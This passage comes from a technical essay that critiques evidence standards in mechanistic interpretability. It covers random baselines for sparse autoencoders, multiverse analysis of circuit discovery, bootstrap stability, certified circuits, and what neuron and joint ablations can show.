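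Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. (They also tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features.) An SAE's encoder decides which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder contains their directions. The three baselines were:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions are random and never change;
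- a frozen encoder, whose weights are random, so that only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Korznikov and colleagues trained them on activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, and scored them in several ways. To score interpretability, they had one copy of GPT-4o-mini describe a feature and another use the description to predict which of 100 passages activated it. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing swaps feature values between tokens, for example from "Tokyo" into "Paris", and tests whether the model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in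 but still gives French as the language spoken there.

The baselines nearly match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. We can express the interpretability gap in bits by treating the scores as pass rates. One feature judged interpretable then gives $\log_2(0.90/0.87)$, or about 0.05 bits, of evidence that it came from the trained SAE and not the baseline. One judged uninterpretable gives 0.38 bits of evidence for the baseline. Going from even odds to 95% confidence would take about 690 features on average. Compared with random guessing, which scores 0.50, an interpretable feature would seem to give 0.85 bits. The bit values and the feature count are calculated here, and they only show the scale because 0.90 and 0.87 are really average classification scores.

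### Do the baselines really match?

No single baseline achieves all the headline scores. These are the results for one common SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
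| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Among the baselines, the frozen decoder does best on probing and the soft-frozen one on editing. Saying that they "match" fully trained SAEs also overstates the result. With three training runs per version, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on explained variance. With so few runs, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions perform equally well.

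I think the more serious problem is that interpretability and sparse probing scores both depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder controls, and freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn. Only the frozen-encoder baseline randomises the part that determines these two scores, and it does worse on both. Its probing score was 0.64, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The figure of 0.05 bits therefore comes from comparing two SAEs with trained encoders. If the comparison were with a random encoder, a feature's interpretability would probably give more evidence than that. The probing score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of 73,728 features will match a concept by chance, just as some voxels in the dead salmon's scan appeared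 active by chance.

Causal editing has a different weakness. An edit that does nothing should still score about 0.5, because the score averages how often the edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. In one failed run on Llama-3-8B, an SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variation in the activations and still scored 0.49, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained version. On that model and on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the baselines match the trained SAEs mostly because editing barely works with any of them. Editing does work on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE there, so what the result shows depends on how random that baseline is.

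### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

Requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Within that limit, a decoder direction that starts perpendicular to some meaningful direction can turn towards it until their cosine is 0.6, about 29 times the typical value for random directions.

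Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline can't find real features. They calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. But this only means that no direction can point exactly at the feature, and many could still point partly towards it.

They also tried tighter limits, which allow a better test of the objection. The second column below is calculated from the geometry, and the last row is the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start:

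| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the editing score falls between 0.80 and 0.95, but the last step, to no movement at all, matters more for the objection. There the editing score falls from 0.68 to 0.56, most of the way to the 0.5 for doing nothing, and explained variance also drops sharply. Even small learned adjustments therefore account for most of the performance on these two measures, and the objection is largely right about them. Probing hardly changes, as expected for a score that depends on the encoder.

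Korznikov and colleagues reply that ordinary SAEs learn in much the same way. A tenth of the way through training, one SAE's explained variance was already 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore a realistic model of how SAEs reach high scores, but a poor null model, because it keeps much of the learning that a null is supposed to remove. The experiment does show that an SAE can score well without any decoder direction closely matching a feature, so a high score doesn't prove such a match.

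### Choosing a null model

A good null model keeps everything except the structure the claim is about. If it removes too much, the method will beat it too easily. Guessing is such a null for probes, because it removes the words along with whatever the network computed from them. If a null removes too little, the method can't beat it even when the claim is true. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations among its possible nulls. A linear probe can undo any rotation, so it should score just as well on the rotated activations, and the likelihood ratio will be 1 whatever the network has learned. The same rotation is a sensible null for a claim about individual neurons, because it mixes the neurons together without losing any information. For circuits, a common choice is a random circuit of the same size.

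A random baseline also sets the zero point on an unfamiliar scale. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* measures how similar the dictionaries of SAEs trained from different random seeds are, and compares the result with the similarity expected between random dictionaries. In runs with limited compute, the SAEs' reconstruction of activations seemed to have stopped improving, but the similarity between their dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random value.

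Researchers can use several random baselines, because rotating activations or shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the network. But comparing with a random network only tests whether there was learned structure to find, and a hypothesis can be false in other ways. The neuron that might detect either doctors or men would probably beat every random baseline, but that wouldn't show which one it detects.

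## Repeating one analysis with different reasonable settings

A result can beat every random baseline and still depend on how the researcher ran the analysis. Two competent analysts may study the same model and get different answers because they chose different settings. Researchers can measure how much these choices affect the result by repeating the analysis under every combination of reasonable settings, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis.

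### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

In August 2026, Mahale repeated automated circuit discovery with different settings on the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small. This method scores each edge by its effect on the output and keeps the edges with the highest scores. Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, took every option from a published implementation, and fixed the plan in advance. One option crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications.

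Ordinary code then turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The claim gives the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). In 8,279 specifications no circuit met the required score, so there was no claim. The other 7,561 divided like this:

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
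|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

Two specifications picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. If all nine claims were equally common, the figure would be 88.9%. The two most common claims contradict each other, since one places the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges. The mean overlap was 14%, about 45 times what two random circuits of 200 edges would share.

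No single choice is responsible for most of the disagreement:

| Choice | Options | Fall in conflicting pairs if everyone made the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 13.8 points |
| Ablation method | 7 | 3.0 |
| Output measure used to score edges | 7 (one crashed) | 3.0 |
| Score a circuit must reach | 3 | 2.5 |
| Type of altered prompt | 4 | 2.2 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 0.8 |
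| Random seed, which picks the prompts | 5 | 0.1 |

### At most 0.85 bits

We can convert this disagreement into bits with the formula for expected information gain, which is the entropy of the claim minus its entropy once we know what is going on inside the model.

Nine possible claims have an entropy of at most $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. The nine shares in the table have an entropy of 2.32 bits. All of those claims are about the same model, so that 2.32 bits of variation comes from the analysts' choices alone. If other models show the same spread, then

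$$\mathrm{EIG} \le 3.17 - 2.32 = 0.85 \text{ bits.}$$

For the layers alone, the maximum is 1.58 bits and the analysts' choices produce 1.33, which leaves 0.25. A reader who learns only that an analyst placed the behaviour in the late layers should therefore expect to gain at most 0.25 bits of information about its actual location.

These figures are calculated from Mahale's table and do not appear in the paper. They assume that the reader doesn't know which settings the analyst used and treats every specification that gave a claim as equally likely. Real analysts tend to use a few popular settings, so they probably agree more often than this. The figures also assume that GPT-2 small is typical. If most other models gave nearly the same claim under every setting, a claim would be more informative. However, 0.85 is an upper limit, reached only if all nine claims were equally common across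 models. If every model produced the same mix of claims as GPT-2 small, a claim would provide no information.

A reader can learn more from a result when the analyst reports the settings. With the metric held fixed, 59.4% of pairs still conflict, which corresponds to at least 1.3 bits of entropy, so a reader who knows the metric could learn at most about 1.9 bits. If the analyst reports every setting, the choices add no uncertainty and the maximum returns to 3.17 bits. But the reader then learns what one procedure produces on this model, which is evidence about the mechanism only if the procedure is good.

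The specifications that gave no claim also affect the calculation, because Mahale's four metrics lost very different shares of them:

| Metric | Specifications without a claim | Share of the remaining claims |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (how much ablating the circuit hurts) | 0.3% | 52% |
| Difference from the full model's output probabilities | 63% | 19% |
| Logit difference | 68% | 17% |
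| Sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone) | 78% | 12% |

Each metric should have supplied a quarter of the claims, but one supplied more than half. The entropy of 2.32 bits therefore comes from an uneven mix of metrics, and an even mix could give a higher or lower value. Mahale disclosed the imbalance before the main run and did not adjust for it afterwards.

### Circuits of 10 edges and of 10,000

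The scoring rule also determined the size of each circuit, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. At each size of 5,000 edges or more, every circuit led to the same claim. These 2,692 circuits must make up about 87% of the circuits that led to the claim "early, distributed", because no other claim is common enough to account for them. The sparse circuits seem to be mostly those with 10 or 20 edges. Both inferences come from comparing Mahale's totals. The two most common claims therefore contradict each other partly because they describe circuits of very different sizes. The ten highest-scoring edges could be in the late layers even though a circuit of 10,000 edges extends across the whole network.

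When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the share of conflicting pairs fell from 73.2% to 27.5%. Random circuits of the same sizes conflicted in 42.3% of pairs, so discovery does find something that random selection doesn't. But the advantage depends on size:

| Edges in the circuit | Conflicting pairs, discovered circuits | Conflicting pairs, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
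| 50 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Random circuits with 1,000 or more edges always agree because they touch every attention head and all other blocks, so they can only lead to one claim. Their agreement is therefore not evidence about the model. The same is probably true of the largest discovered circuits.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M, which has a different architecture, but had not done so when the paper appeared. The grid includes only methods that the software library supports, so it leaves out at least one defensible kind of ablation.

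### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

The main objection to counting disagreements between circuits comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. If several edges are interchangeable, small differences in the prompts can determine which ones a discovery algorithm keeps.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks on a task with two rules. One cue meant the network should copy an answer from the prompt, and another meant it should recall a memorised pairing. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests found differences in both the edges and what the circuits did. This makes the tests' failure to find such differences in the original copying task much better evidence that the mechanism was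 the same.

Mahale responds to the objection by comparing which prompts each circuit gets right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, which is barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.015). Mahale concludes that the circuits don't do the same thing.

The low kappa is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. The least accurate circuits got only 51% of prompts right, and two circuits that barely work will make unrelated mistakes even if they belong to the same mechanism. The most accurate circuits got 95% right and agreed on 92% of prompts, so their low kappa depends on a small number of errors. A better test would be to check whether edges found under one condition also help under another, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

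### Resampling and rewording the prompts

The random seed hardly mattered in Mahale's grid, but the choice of prompts can matter much more in other set-ups. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), who also worked on the XOR study, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. For many edges, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. Most discovery tools use a faster approximation based on gradients, and with one of these the standard deviation was often larger than the average. A cut-off then determines which edges are in the circuit, so a small difference in an edge's average effect can decide whether it is included.

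They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts by sampling with replacement (a bootstrap) and searched for a circuit in each. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.56, where 1 means the circuits are identical. The average was 0.79 with entirely new prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

Oddly, reusing the same prompts gave less stable circuits than writing new ones. A likely reason is that many of the bootstrap circuits matched the full model poorly. On the name-choosing task, bootstrap circuits from two versions of Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of prompts, compared with 15% to 22% for circuits from new prompts. Stability also varied by task. GPT-2 small's circuits had an average overlap of 0.67 for choosing names, but were identical every time for subject-verb agreement.

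Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the prompts. For one Llama model on the name-choosing task, two versions of the method produced circuits of nine and six edges that shared one edge. On a task about choosing a later year, circuits of 10 and 28 edges shared three. (These shared-edge counts were calculated from the published overlaps.) In each comparison the two circuits had almost the same error rate, so error rate gave no reason to prefer either. But both circuits for the name-choosing task had an error rate of 69%, and with error rates that high it is not surprising that they differed.

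There is also more agreement than these overlaps suggest. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, and only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any of them. The same number of random circuits would have included about 8,500 different edges, even with only 30 edges each, which is probably below the real average. So the analyses consistently treat almost all edges as unimportant, but they differ in which of the remaining few they include in the circuit. The paper reports that only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, though its list of individual frequencies shows only four.

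Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. They also warn that instability doesn't prove that several explanations fit the data equally well, as several did in the XOR networks. Some of the instability may be noise that more prompts or better estimates would remove.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) changed the approximation to test whether estimation error contributes to this instability. The standard method averages an edge's gradient over several steps between the altered prompt and the original one. The paper's version weights each step by how far the activation moves during it. Circuits found from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as with the standard method, and sometimes considerably more,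 so part of the instability was estimation error.

When changing a prompt's wording changes the circuit found, the difference can come from the model itself. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small's verb-agreement task, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. The model apparently uses different edges for sentences with different structures. Researchers can learn about this difference by studying each template separately, but they will see it as noise if they are looking for a single verb-agreement circuit. The number of possible templates is unlimited, however, and Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers them all.

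### Fifty trained copies of a fly's visual system

Training adds another source of variation. Biologists have mapped the neurons in a fruit fly's visual system, and flyvis is a neural network with the same wiring. It has 64 cell types and 734 adjustable parameters. Its developers trained it to detect motion in video and released 50 trained copies. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) ran the same experiments on all 50.

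One experiment silenced the output of T4 and T5, the cells that detect motion in real flies. In 40 of the 50 copies, the network then reproduced its normal answer on at most two of eight test clips, but two copies still did so on six. Silencing these cells also removes 8 of the 34 cell types that the network's output stage reads directly, so the result doesn't show that the motion computation depends on T4 and T5.

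Another experiment began with a core set of 21 cell types and added others one at a time, looking for a small circuit that restored the direction preferences of T4 and T5. The search succeeded in 25 copies and failed in 25. Someone who knows the wiring, the training task and the search procedure therefore still has a full bit of uncertainty about whether the search will work in the next copy, compared with 0.72 bits for the silencing experiment (both figures are calculated from Dhawan's counts). Some details do carry over between copies, since all 25 successful circuits included the cell type Mi1. The success rate also depended on the criterion. Six of the first ten copies passed the original one, but only two passed when Dhawan also required the cells to respond about as strongly as in the full network.

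FlyHack also shows which kinds of claim are most sensitive to settings. In ten of the copies, Dhawan measured the effect of each of the 604 types of connection separately, by replacing its signal with an average from other clips. A gradient approximation designed for this kind of replacement ranked the effects almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.87, while one designed for zero ablation had a correlation of only 0.13.

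Yet both approximations were good at finding the most important connections. The matched approximation ranked one of the 20 most important connections above one of the others 97% of the time, and the mismatched approximation did so 93% of the time. A claim about which connections matter can therefore be roughly right even when the settings make the estimated effect sizes nearly meaningless.

### Keeping only the edges that survive

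One remedy is to repeat the analysis many times and keep only what the repetitions agree on. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this with a mathematical guarantee. They delete each example in the dataset with probability $p$, run an existing discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge joins the certified circuit if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs. If it is missing from more than that fraction, the method certifies that it doesn't belong. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the edge out.

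The guarantee covers changes to the dataset. Suppose somebody adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. A run that happens to delete all the changed examples gives the same result as before, and this occurs with probability $p^r$. The changes can therefore alter an edge's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. An edge that started above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)$ is at least one half, so the largest number of changes the guarantee covers is

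$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

For the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$, which gives $r = 9$. Changing any nine prompts can't reduce an edge's share of the votes from 90% to below 53%.

Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged, but their proof only guarantees that each edge keeps its majority. An edge could fall from 91% of the votes to 54% and still have a majority, but drop out of the circuit because it no longer exceeds the threshold $\tau$.

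The guarantee can also look stronger than it is. For two other language tasks, it covers between 42 and 59 changes, mostly because each run uses so little of the data. The datasets contain 100 prompts, and each prompt is deleted with 99% probability, so a run would keep one prompt on average, and 37% of runs would keep none unless the procedure excludes empty samples. For image models, where the main experiments used 50 images per class, the guarantee covers one changed image.

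On the name-choosing task, the certified circuit still got every test prompt right with 13% of GPT-2 small's edges, while the ordinary method needed 30%. For an image model, repeating the procedure with different random deletions gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.97. It took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search, because the program can reuse the scores for each image.

The accuracy figures for image models need more caution. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model only 7%. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that does so much better than the model is clearly not reproducing the model's behaviour. (Tests on models with known circuits have found that faithfulness scores,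 too, can prefer the worse circuit.)

The guarantee also holds only if the algorithm and all its settings stay the same. In Mahale's grid, the choice of prompts mattered least and the choice of metric mattered most, so a certificate would have protected against changes in the prompts but not against the larger effect of changing the metric. If the discovery algorithm has a systematic bias, the bias will appear in nearly every run, and the method will certify the biased result.

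*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the same idea to the analyst's threshold for removing weak connections. The method calculates the connections between features once, prunes them in several ways, and keeps only the connections that survive every time. The resulting circuits were about one-fortieth the size of all the pruned versions combined. In a patching test on 20 prompts, their components produced 57% of the effect of the combined set, compared with 20% for the same number of random components. The method has no formal guarantee, and every pruned version starts from the same calculation, so an error in that calculation could appear in all of them.

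Other guarantees cover how a circuit behaves rather than how it was found. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that a circuit agrees with the full model on every input within a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. Another circuit might still pass the same test. The proofs also require exact verification software, which limits them to small image models.

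Mahale proposes that analysts publish the disagreement by listing every setting a competent person could defend, running all the combinations, and reporting the share that supports their claim. They would still have to judge which settings are defensible, but not which are right. The most lenient standard Mahale considers would require 80% of specifications to agree. The most common claim about GPT-2 small had 41% agreement, and the simplest statement in the study, which had only two possible versions, had 73%.

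## Ablating one group of components, and ablating every subset

Mahale changed the settings of an analysis to see whether its conclusion held. Researchers can also change which components they ablate. Most published demonstrations ablate one chosen group of components once. An ablation suite is a planned set of many ablations, and its combined results can distinguish between explanations that predict the same result for a single ablation.

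### Eighteen neurons and a Lion King riddle

A typical demonstration comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata for the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that people can understand most individual neurons in large language models. A neuron here is one hidden unit in the blocks that transform the information at each position. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-weight model, covered the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, and about 90% of these sides seemed to have one main function.

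Qwen3-32B answers "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*, when given a riddle about the Pride Lands, the film's setting. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Goodfire removed 18 neurons that an automated tracing method had linked to the film, and the model answered "Simba", the hero, instead. The probability of "Scar" was 24% after this removal, compared with 91% when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

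This rules out the explanation that the 18 neurons have no effect on the answer. It also counts against the explanation that removing any 18 neurons from those layers would change the answer. If Goodfire drew only one random group, the p-value formula for null models gives 0.5, which is at most 1 bit of evidence that the chosen group is unusual. The gap between 24% and 91% suggests more evidence than that, but how much more depends on how widely random groups vary, which can't be estimated from one draw.

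A group of 18 neurons has 262,143 non-empty subsets, and any of these could be the set of neurons that matter. In every case, removing all 18 would change the answer, so the demonstration provides zero bits of evidence about which subset it is. It also doesn't show whether other neurons could do the same, whether the 18 effects add up or depend on each other, or whether the neurons carry any information about the film. The public account doesn't give the reason for choosing 18 or the values that replaced the neurons' activations. Cammarata's broader argument doesn't depend on this example, though.

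### Every subset of 12 neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, by Ömer Yavuz, investigated these questions in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, so Yavuz could measure all of them.

In Yavuz's first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". He recorded the margin, the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one. He chose 12 neurons from two layers, picking those whose zero ablation seemed to lower the margin most.

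The group passed every usual check. Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, and zeroing 12 random neurons did nothing. The sum of the single effects predicted the effect of each subset almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99. The subsets kept nearly the same order when he reworded the questions, and the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. He then replaced their activations with something other than zero:

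| What replaced the activations of the 12 neurons | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | −27% |
| Values from another capital question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| The average over other capital questions | 0% |

The neurons' activations are almost constant from one question to the next. They are typically about 2.5 in size, and on a given question they differ from their average over the other questions by only about 0.12. Zeroing them removes a constant that the model needs for questions in this format, and there is no sign that it removes any information about Paris.

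The 4,096 zero ablations couldn't have shown whether the neurons carry information about Paris or supply a constant, because zeroing them should lower the margin in either case. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore close to 1 for every subset, whereas a single run using the neurons' values from another question can distinguish them. The successful transfer to new questions was a warning sign, since neurons that store a fact about France have no obvious reason to matter for a question about Sweden.

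### From Scar to Simba in smaller models

Yavuz's second study is closer to Goodfire's demonstration. He wrote 20 questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. The three models he tested gave nearly all the separate facts correctly but combined them correctly only about half the time. A typical mistake was to stop at the intermediate answer. For each model, he kept the 10 or 11 questions it answered correctly by a clear margin.

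For each question, he ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of 12 neurons into the run on the full question. An answer "flips" if the intermediate answer now has a higher logit than the correct one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where patching all 12 flips the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
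| Questions where patching 12 random neurons does | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips it | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Smallest subset for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no shared neuron each do it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Ablating a few neurons was often enough to flip the answer. In 17 of the 28 questions where the answer flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common would each have supported a demonstration like Goodfire's. A researcher who found either subset could have reported it as "the" neurons behind the answer.

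Separate subsets can each flip the answer even if the model has no spare copy of the mechanism. If effects add up, and the full group moves the margin by more than twice what a flip requires, the group can often be split into two parts that each flip the answer. Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Among questions with a margin below 4 logits, 13 of 15 had separate flipping subsets, compared with 4 of 13 questions with larger margins. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the comparison is only exploratory. He also identified the separate subsets from the model's logits, without checking what text the model would write.

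The patched neurons carry more specific information than those in the capital-city study, but information about Simba doesn't explain the whole effect. Patching the same neurons on a different question, with values from that question's own first step, typically moved the margin by only 9% to 18%. But patching them with values from another two-step question, which contain nothing about Simba, still reduced the margin by 85% to 92%. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer.

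Yavuz didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and a 32-billion-weight model may behave differently. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. A group of 12 or 18 may be a small fraction of the neurons that matter in a large model.

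### What joint ablations can show

Joint ablations are useful because the effect of removing two components together doesn't follow from the effects of removing each alone. Suppose a behaviour is worth 2 units of logit difference, and consider six explanations of how components A and B are involved:

| Explanation | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
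| Only A matters | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Each contributes half | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both are necessary | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Either is sufficient | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the six explanations are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 2.58 bits. Ablating A and B together, as a group demonstration does, provides only 0.65 bits, because five of the six explanations predict the same loss. Ablating A and B separately provides 2.25 bits. The separate ablations fail to distinguish only "neither matters" from "either is sufficient", which both predict two null results. A researcher who gets two null results should therefore also run the joint ablation, which provides the one bit needed to decide between them.

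The interaction between A and B is the joint loss minus the two separate losses:

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

The interaction is +2 if either component is sufficient, −2 if both are necessary, and 0 for the other four explanations. The sign matters because people use "redundancy" for both cases. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies a network trained on gene activity and reports all seven possible ablations for each of eight sets of three features. Earlier work on the same model had tested 20 pairs, and the joint effect was always smaller than the sum of the separate ones. The paper calls this redundancy, but a spare component would produce an interaction with the opposite sign.

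### Self-repair

Self-repair is when other components make up for an ablated one, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured it in their own set-up in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the preference for the right name by 0.28 logits, from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

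There is a proof that any method that scores heads one at a time in the intact model can give a completely dormant backup head the same score as an irrelevant head. Ranking all 144 heads by the effect of ablating each one alone may therefore place the backups near the bottom, however many prompts the researcher uses.

Their solution is to measure each head's effect twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This growth is exactly the sum of all the head's interactions with the name movers, including those that involve two or three name movers at once, so two ablation runs per head are enough and not every combination has to be tested.

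Given one documented backup and one other head, this ranking places the backup higher 94% of the time. Single ablation does so 60% of the time, and the best of the other methods that use only the intact model does so 67% of the time. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed one of these sets instead of the name movers, the ranking placed the backup higher only 40% of the time, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

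The 94% is partly to be expected, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by how they respond when the name movers are removed. The method also needs someone to supply the main components first. But on eight other models, adding the heads the method selected made circuits more complete than adding the same number of random heads.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, found a similar pattern. Ablating heads in pairs revealed three that could substitute for one another. Another head stood out when the researchers ablated it but looked unremarkable on all six of their measures of attention patterns.

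### Do backups switch on?

Ablations show that backups compensate, but there are at least two possible explanations. A backup might switch on when the main signal disappears, or it might have been counteracting the signal all along, so that removing the signal also removes the opposition. A full ablation would give the same result in either case because it compares only two points, with the signal and without it.

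Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, separated them by removing the signal in steps. They gave four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights pairs of true and false statements, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict on whether a statement was true. Each of these neurons has a different activation on the two statements in a pair. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, and −1 sets it to the value from the other statement.

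If a backup switches on, its contribution should stay flat until the dose is low enough and then rise, whereas if it always opposes the signal, its contribution should change in proportion to the dose. The researchers fitted a straight line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results at +½ and −½, with a median error of 9% of the range over which a unit's contribution varied. Of the 81 units that the main neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. On the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the straight line, and all seven opposed the signal.

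This is good evidence against an abrupt switch for most of these units. It is weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, since Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves would also fit, and the response levels off beyond a dose of −1.

Opposition may not account for all self-repair, either. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten Pythia-410M heads that retrieve earlier text, one after another. As more were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, while other heads that had been suppressing copied text did so less, until almost no suppression remained by the tenth removal. Ablating all ten at once would have shown only the combined result.

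### Why 4,096 runs don't give 4,096 bits

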